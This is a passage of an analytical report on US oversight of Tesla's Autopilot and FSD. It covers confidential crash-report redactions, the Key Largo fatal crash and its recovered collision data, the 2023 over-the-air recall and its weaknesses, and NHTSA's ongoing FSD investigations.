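Under the reporting order, a company may ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written crash narrative. NHTSA still receives this information, but the public file replaces it with a label, according to the agency's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*. Federal law bars NHTSA from releasing the material unless its chief counsel rejects the confidentiality request.

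Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, by Electrek's count, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla says publication would cause it "financial harm". A software version might help a competitor, but a description of a car turning left in front of a truck is less likely to reveal a trade secret. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* similarly accepts that some technical details may need protection but objects to the redaction of narratives.

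In 2026 Electrek began working around the redactions by matching Tesla's reports to fatal crashes in the local news. The reports still give the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time in UTC. Electrek converts the time to local time and checks it against the time police gave. It also checks that the vehicle and the fatal outcome match, and that no other crash that month fits. It then asks the investigating agencies for records that Tesla won't release. By October 15, 2026, it had confirmed nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance.

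An 82-year-old man died in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, when a Model 3 went through a stop sign and hit the car he was in. Police said only that the Tesla had failed to stop, but Tesla's report listed driver assistance as "verified engaged". In another New Jersey case, Electrek noticed that a death in Vineland was missing from the federal data, and a matching report appeared in the next release.

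The project shows that police accounts and news stories can miss the involvement of driver assistance. It can't show how often they do, because Electrek can match only crashes that made the news and have enough detail in the file. It also can't establish causes. Two of the nine drivers died when trucks or cars hit their stopped Model 3s from behind on a highway. The software may have stopped the cars for no reason, or as designed because the drivers weren't responding to alarms. In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road at 104 miles an hour, and the public file doesn't show whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. Some of the cars were turning or at a stop sign, so Electrek infers that they were using FSD, which is plausible but less certain than the matches.

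### The Key Largo crash

Even a complete crash report only summarizes what the car recorded. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

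McGee was also pressing the accelerator. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 miles an hour, according to Tesla, and he was overriding it to hold 60 while the screen displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake. Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the trial that no other car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. This is a serious objection to blaming Autopilot for failing to brake.

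It is a weaker answer to the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers better. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for ignoring attention warnings in the three months he had owned the car, including one on that drive. Each one disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive.

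### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla compiles what the company calls a *collision snapshot*, data showing what its cameras detected and what its software was doing. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that McGee's car uploaded one almost immediately. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. These steps were automatic and standard, but an Autopilot engineer's testimony indicated that someone at Tesla had probably also taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database.

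About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician gave him a thumb drive of data that he said was corrupted. The technician testified that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla later withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its indexes for the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. That October, he searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot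 had been on its servers all along.

Joel Smith, Tesla's attorney, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought too much had gone wrong for it to be an accident. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on the dispute in April 2025, in a *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*. She was not persuaded that Tesla had willfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy it, and she refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment. But she found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce the evidence, and she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing it.

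Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. That order appears to come from a different lawsuit, since CleanTechnica (2025) attributes it to Michael Robinson, a Florida state judge.

### What the recovered data showed

The hacker's video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. With the car moving at a steady 60 miles an hour, these detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The software's planned path still ran through the Tahoe.

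So the cameras did detect what was ahead. Braking hard at the first detection might have stopped the car or slowed it a great deal, but only if the software had been designed to brake for an object beyond the end of the road and to overrule a driver pressing the accelerator. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could brake for such an object. The plaintiffs' complaint about warnings doesn't depend on braking, but a warning 1.9 seconds before impact would have given the driver, who was looking for his phone, very little time to respond. In their motion for sanctions, the plaintiffs claimed that other data would show the radar picking up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or about four seconds, away. An alert at that point would have been much more useful.

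Smith told the jury the snapshot helped Tesla because it proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching. The two camera detections don't prove that on their own, since 1.9 seconds is little time to react even for an alert driver. But a person watching the road might have seen the stop sign and flashing light well before the cameras detected the Tahoe, and McGee admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention.

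### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. The 33% is a legal judgment about fault and doesn't measure how much Autopilot contributed to the crash. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Post that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Tesla complained in its motion that the plaintiffs had used an irrelevant "sideshow" to suggest a cover-up that Bloom had already declined to find.

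Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to roughly $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business group, also wants the verdict overturned.

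Families in future crashes may have a harder time getting the evidence, whatever the court decides. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to the data in its cars, and that he couldn't extract the data if the same crash happened today.

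## Software recalls and the limits of self-certification

In the United States, NHTSA can usually act on crash evidence only after customers have the system. Its strongest tool is a recall, which for a Tesla is often just a software update. Tesla's critics object to both the timing and the remedy.

### How a system reaches the road

Under *self-certification*, a manufacturer works out which federal safety standards apply to a new model, checks the car against them and declares that it complies. It can then sell the car without government approval. NHTSA can audit the declaration later. It can also look for a *defect* that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even in a car that meets every standard. A defect investigation usually starts as a preliminary evaluation and may become an engineering analysis, a more detailed study that can lead to a recall.

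In 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and on September 3 it put a small number into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is examining the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car.

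Level 2 software gets even less scrutiny before sale. No federal standard governs where such a system may operate or how closely it must watch the driver, so the manufacturer has little to certify. If NHTSA objects to the design, it has to argue that the design is defective.

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The Dutch authority, RDW, was still reviewing FSD in March 2026, according to CBT News, more than five years after the first American customers got the beta. If FSD saves lives, as Tesla maintains, that delay led to avoidable deaths. Approval before sale also depends on the quality of the evidence the authority receives, and Tesla gave Dutch and Swedish officials the same disputed safety statistics it had used with investors.

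### Autopilot on roads with cross-traffic

Jeremy Banner died in a crash on a Florida highway with cross-traffic, which was outside Autopilot's operational design domain. No federal standard required Tesla to stop Autopilot from turning on there. Siddiqui discussed the crash on PBS NewsHour in December 2023, in an interview published by Brangham and Hastings. He compared it to Joshua Brown's death in 2016 and asked why the system was working "somewhere a truck could be pulling into".

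The Post had just reported eight crashes on unsuitable roads. Brangham suggested there was no real way to make drivers follow Tesla's warnings. "There is a way," Siddiqui answered. "I don't know if there's a regulatory will." He said NHTSA had called the issue complex and resource-intensive, and that it preferred voluntary compliance to being seen to impose a restriction. That preference is Siddiqui's interpretation of the agency's motives, but it fits the recall Tesla had filed the day before.

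### The 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and kept 467 for analysis, which its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides into three groups. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally turned off the automatic steering, typically by putting force on the wheel.

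The investigators found that Autopilot did more of the driving than other manufacturers' systems and was easier to turn on, which invited confidence, while its checks on the driver were weak. NHTSA called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The agency linked "foreseeable driver misuse" to at least 13 fatal crashes. The word "foreseeable" matters because Tesla had answered the Post by blaming misuse, and a company can be expected to design for misuse it can predict.

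NHTSA took its concerns to Tesla in October 2023. On December 12 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, and conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists the five parts of the remedy:

- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention alerts became larger and moved higher on the screen.
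- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- It demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- Drivers could choose a setting in which overriding the steering also canceled cruise control, so that the car slowed noticeably and they knew they had to take over.

One of the problems listed in the letter is that "Autopilot can be engaged off-highway". Tesla responded by requiring drivers to pay more attention on those roads, but they could still turn Autopilot on there. The last item on the list, meant for drivers who don't realize that Autopilot has stopped steering, was off by default in cars that received the update. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

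In The Washington Post's *Recalling Almost Every Tesla in America Won't Fix Safety Issues, Experts Say* (2023), Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, called the recall "a missed opportunity" and said he had yet to see an argument for letting people use Autopilot on roads that could have cross-traffic. Tesla argued that its figures showed Autopilot made driving safer, but drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, so those figures are weak evidence of its safety on roads with cross-traffic. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Post, tried the recall update in his own Model Y that month and reported that the car went through two stop signs without slowing.

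Philip Koopman thought Tesla had offered "the least possible remedy" to find out how little NHTSA would accept (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). Missy Cummings had a more basic objection to relying on alerts. She told Krisher that a driver can face the road and still "be a million miles away in your head". If she is right, better monitoring would not have been enough, and the case for restricting which roads the system can be used on is stronger.

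### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on April 25, 2024, and on the same day opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update, with no reported injuries, as NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records. All three kinds of crash were still happening:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update installed |
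|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver canceled the steering by accident | 111 | 5 |

The columns cover very different periods and numbers of miles, so they can't show whether crashes became rarer. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison. NHTSA's own tests were more damaging, because its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began with the cabin camera covered.

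NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion in the two and a half years since. Tesla no longer sells Autopilot, so the question now mainly concerns the about two million cars already on the road.

### What a remote update can and cannot fix

An *over-the-air recall* reaches cars quickly because owners don't have to find time to visit a garage. Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of the recalled cars, or 90%, by its report for the first quarter of 2024, and nearly 99% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

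Such updates can also solve the problem. In 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose power steering and fixed them remotely, and NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). In April 2026 NHTSA had also closed an investigation into a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes involving the feature, mostly at low speed, and no injuries.

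A software update can be a real recall, and critics who deny this are wrong. The 2023 remedy was weak because of what Tesla put in the update. Tesla could have used the same update to keep Autopilot off roads with cross-traffic, and the restriction would have reached most of the fleet within months.

One weakness of software remedies is that the company can change them again. After the recall, Tesla adjusted the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that begins when a driver turns on Autopilot, and NHTSA said it would examine why. Tesla also sent out updates to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and by high-speed turn lanes without making them part of the recall. These may well have been improvements, but a regulator who approves a software setting can't assume it will stay in the car as a new brake part would.

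It is also hard to tell from a description whether new software will behave differently in traffic. Waymo completed a software fix in November 2025 after its cars committed school bus violations. A year later, according to CBT News, NHTSA was asking whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards.

Software updates also cannot add sensors to a car. Some of the recalled Teslas had no cabin camera, so Tesla had to set a different threshold for suspending their drivers. In mid-2021 the company also began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, a decision that is now part of a federal investigation of FSD.

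### The open investigations of FSD

Glare, fog and dust can blind a camera. FSD is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether it does, covering about 2.4 million cars. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the collision, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

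Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also thought it might be missing crashes, because gaps in Tesla's internal data and labeling had made them hard to identify.

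The agency sent Tesla another long list of questions in July. It asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which in May it had declined to require from all companies. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The title suggests that radar has safety benefits, but it doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

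NHTSA opened the other investigation, which covers about 2.9 million cars, in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed no one. The agency is examining whether FSD makes these errors too suddenly for a supervising driver to intervene. If so, even a perfectly attentive driver would be an inadequate safeguard.

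Several of the red-light incidents were at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Tesla's answers in the wider inquiry were due on January 19, 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them to February 23. Tesla had said it was answering three large requests at once and had 8,313 records left to check by hand. The inquiry still seems to be at the preliminary stage.

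### Whether regulators were outpaced

Observers often say that software changes too fast for regulators, and the visibility investigation supports them. NHTSA spent 17 months on the preliminary stage alone. By then customers were driving with version 14 of FSD, while the fatal crash had happened in 2023. Slow investigations can also hurt Tesla. In 2022 the agency began investigating 695,000 Teslas over complaints that they braked for no reason, and it did not close the case until July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)).

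But a lack of will, which is Siddiqui's explanation, fits what happened with Autopilot better than speed does. When Brown died in 2016, drivers could turn Autopilot on where trucks crossed the road, and they still could after the recall seven years later, even though the NTSB had told Tesla to restrict it. NHTSA had plenty of time to understand this flaw, and its own investigators described it clearly. Still, an agency that has to sift through 956 crashes to prove a defect is also short of resources.

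Cummings, who had worked at NHTSA, was more hopeful in May 2024. She told Krisher that the government was clunky but "the feedback loop is working", and she thought the agency's leaders were now convinced there was a problem. Her view was reasonable when they had just reopened the question of the recall, but it is harder to hold now that the inquiry has gone so long without a published result.

Investigators can move quickly on a single crash. On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had reportedly been using driver assistance. Within three days, NHTSA had opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The NTSB also investigated, and by July 16 it had found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator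 all the way down, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) drew the natural conclusion from this. Why the driver pressed the pedal is a separate question. Anyone who counted the Katy crash as an FSD failure in June would have had to reconsider within a month, which is a good reason to be careful about counting the other crashes on the federal list the same way.

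Tesla can also point to the Model Y's pass in NHTSA's new driver-assistance benchmark, which is evidence that the car is good at avoiding some crashes. The benchmark covers features such as automatic braking for pedestrians and blind-spot warnings, but not how well a person supervises FSD after a month of uneventful driving. A Model Y can therefore pass while NHTSA investigates the software it runs.

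### Who decides what counts as self-driving

Many of the rules depend on a system's SAE level, and the manufacturer chooses which level to claim. Tesla classifies its ride service in California as Level 2, with a human driver responsible for the car. Under that classification, the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles don't apply. Tesla made a similar argument about the FSD beta. The federal crash reporting order is also looser for Level 2 systems.

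The classification also determines who is responsible for a traffic violation. NHTSA holds the driver of a Level 2 car fully responsible for obeying the law, even when the software makes the mistake. For Tesla's Robotaxis, the agency is looking at the system itself. In October 2026 it began reviewing a petition, supported by three videos, which alleges that the Robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

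Treating the two services differently is reasonable because a driver who can brake is a real safeguard. But the California service relies on that driver just as the FSD beta relied on its customers, and the lighter rules make sense only if the driver is paying attention.
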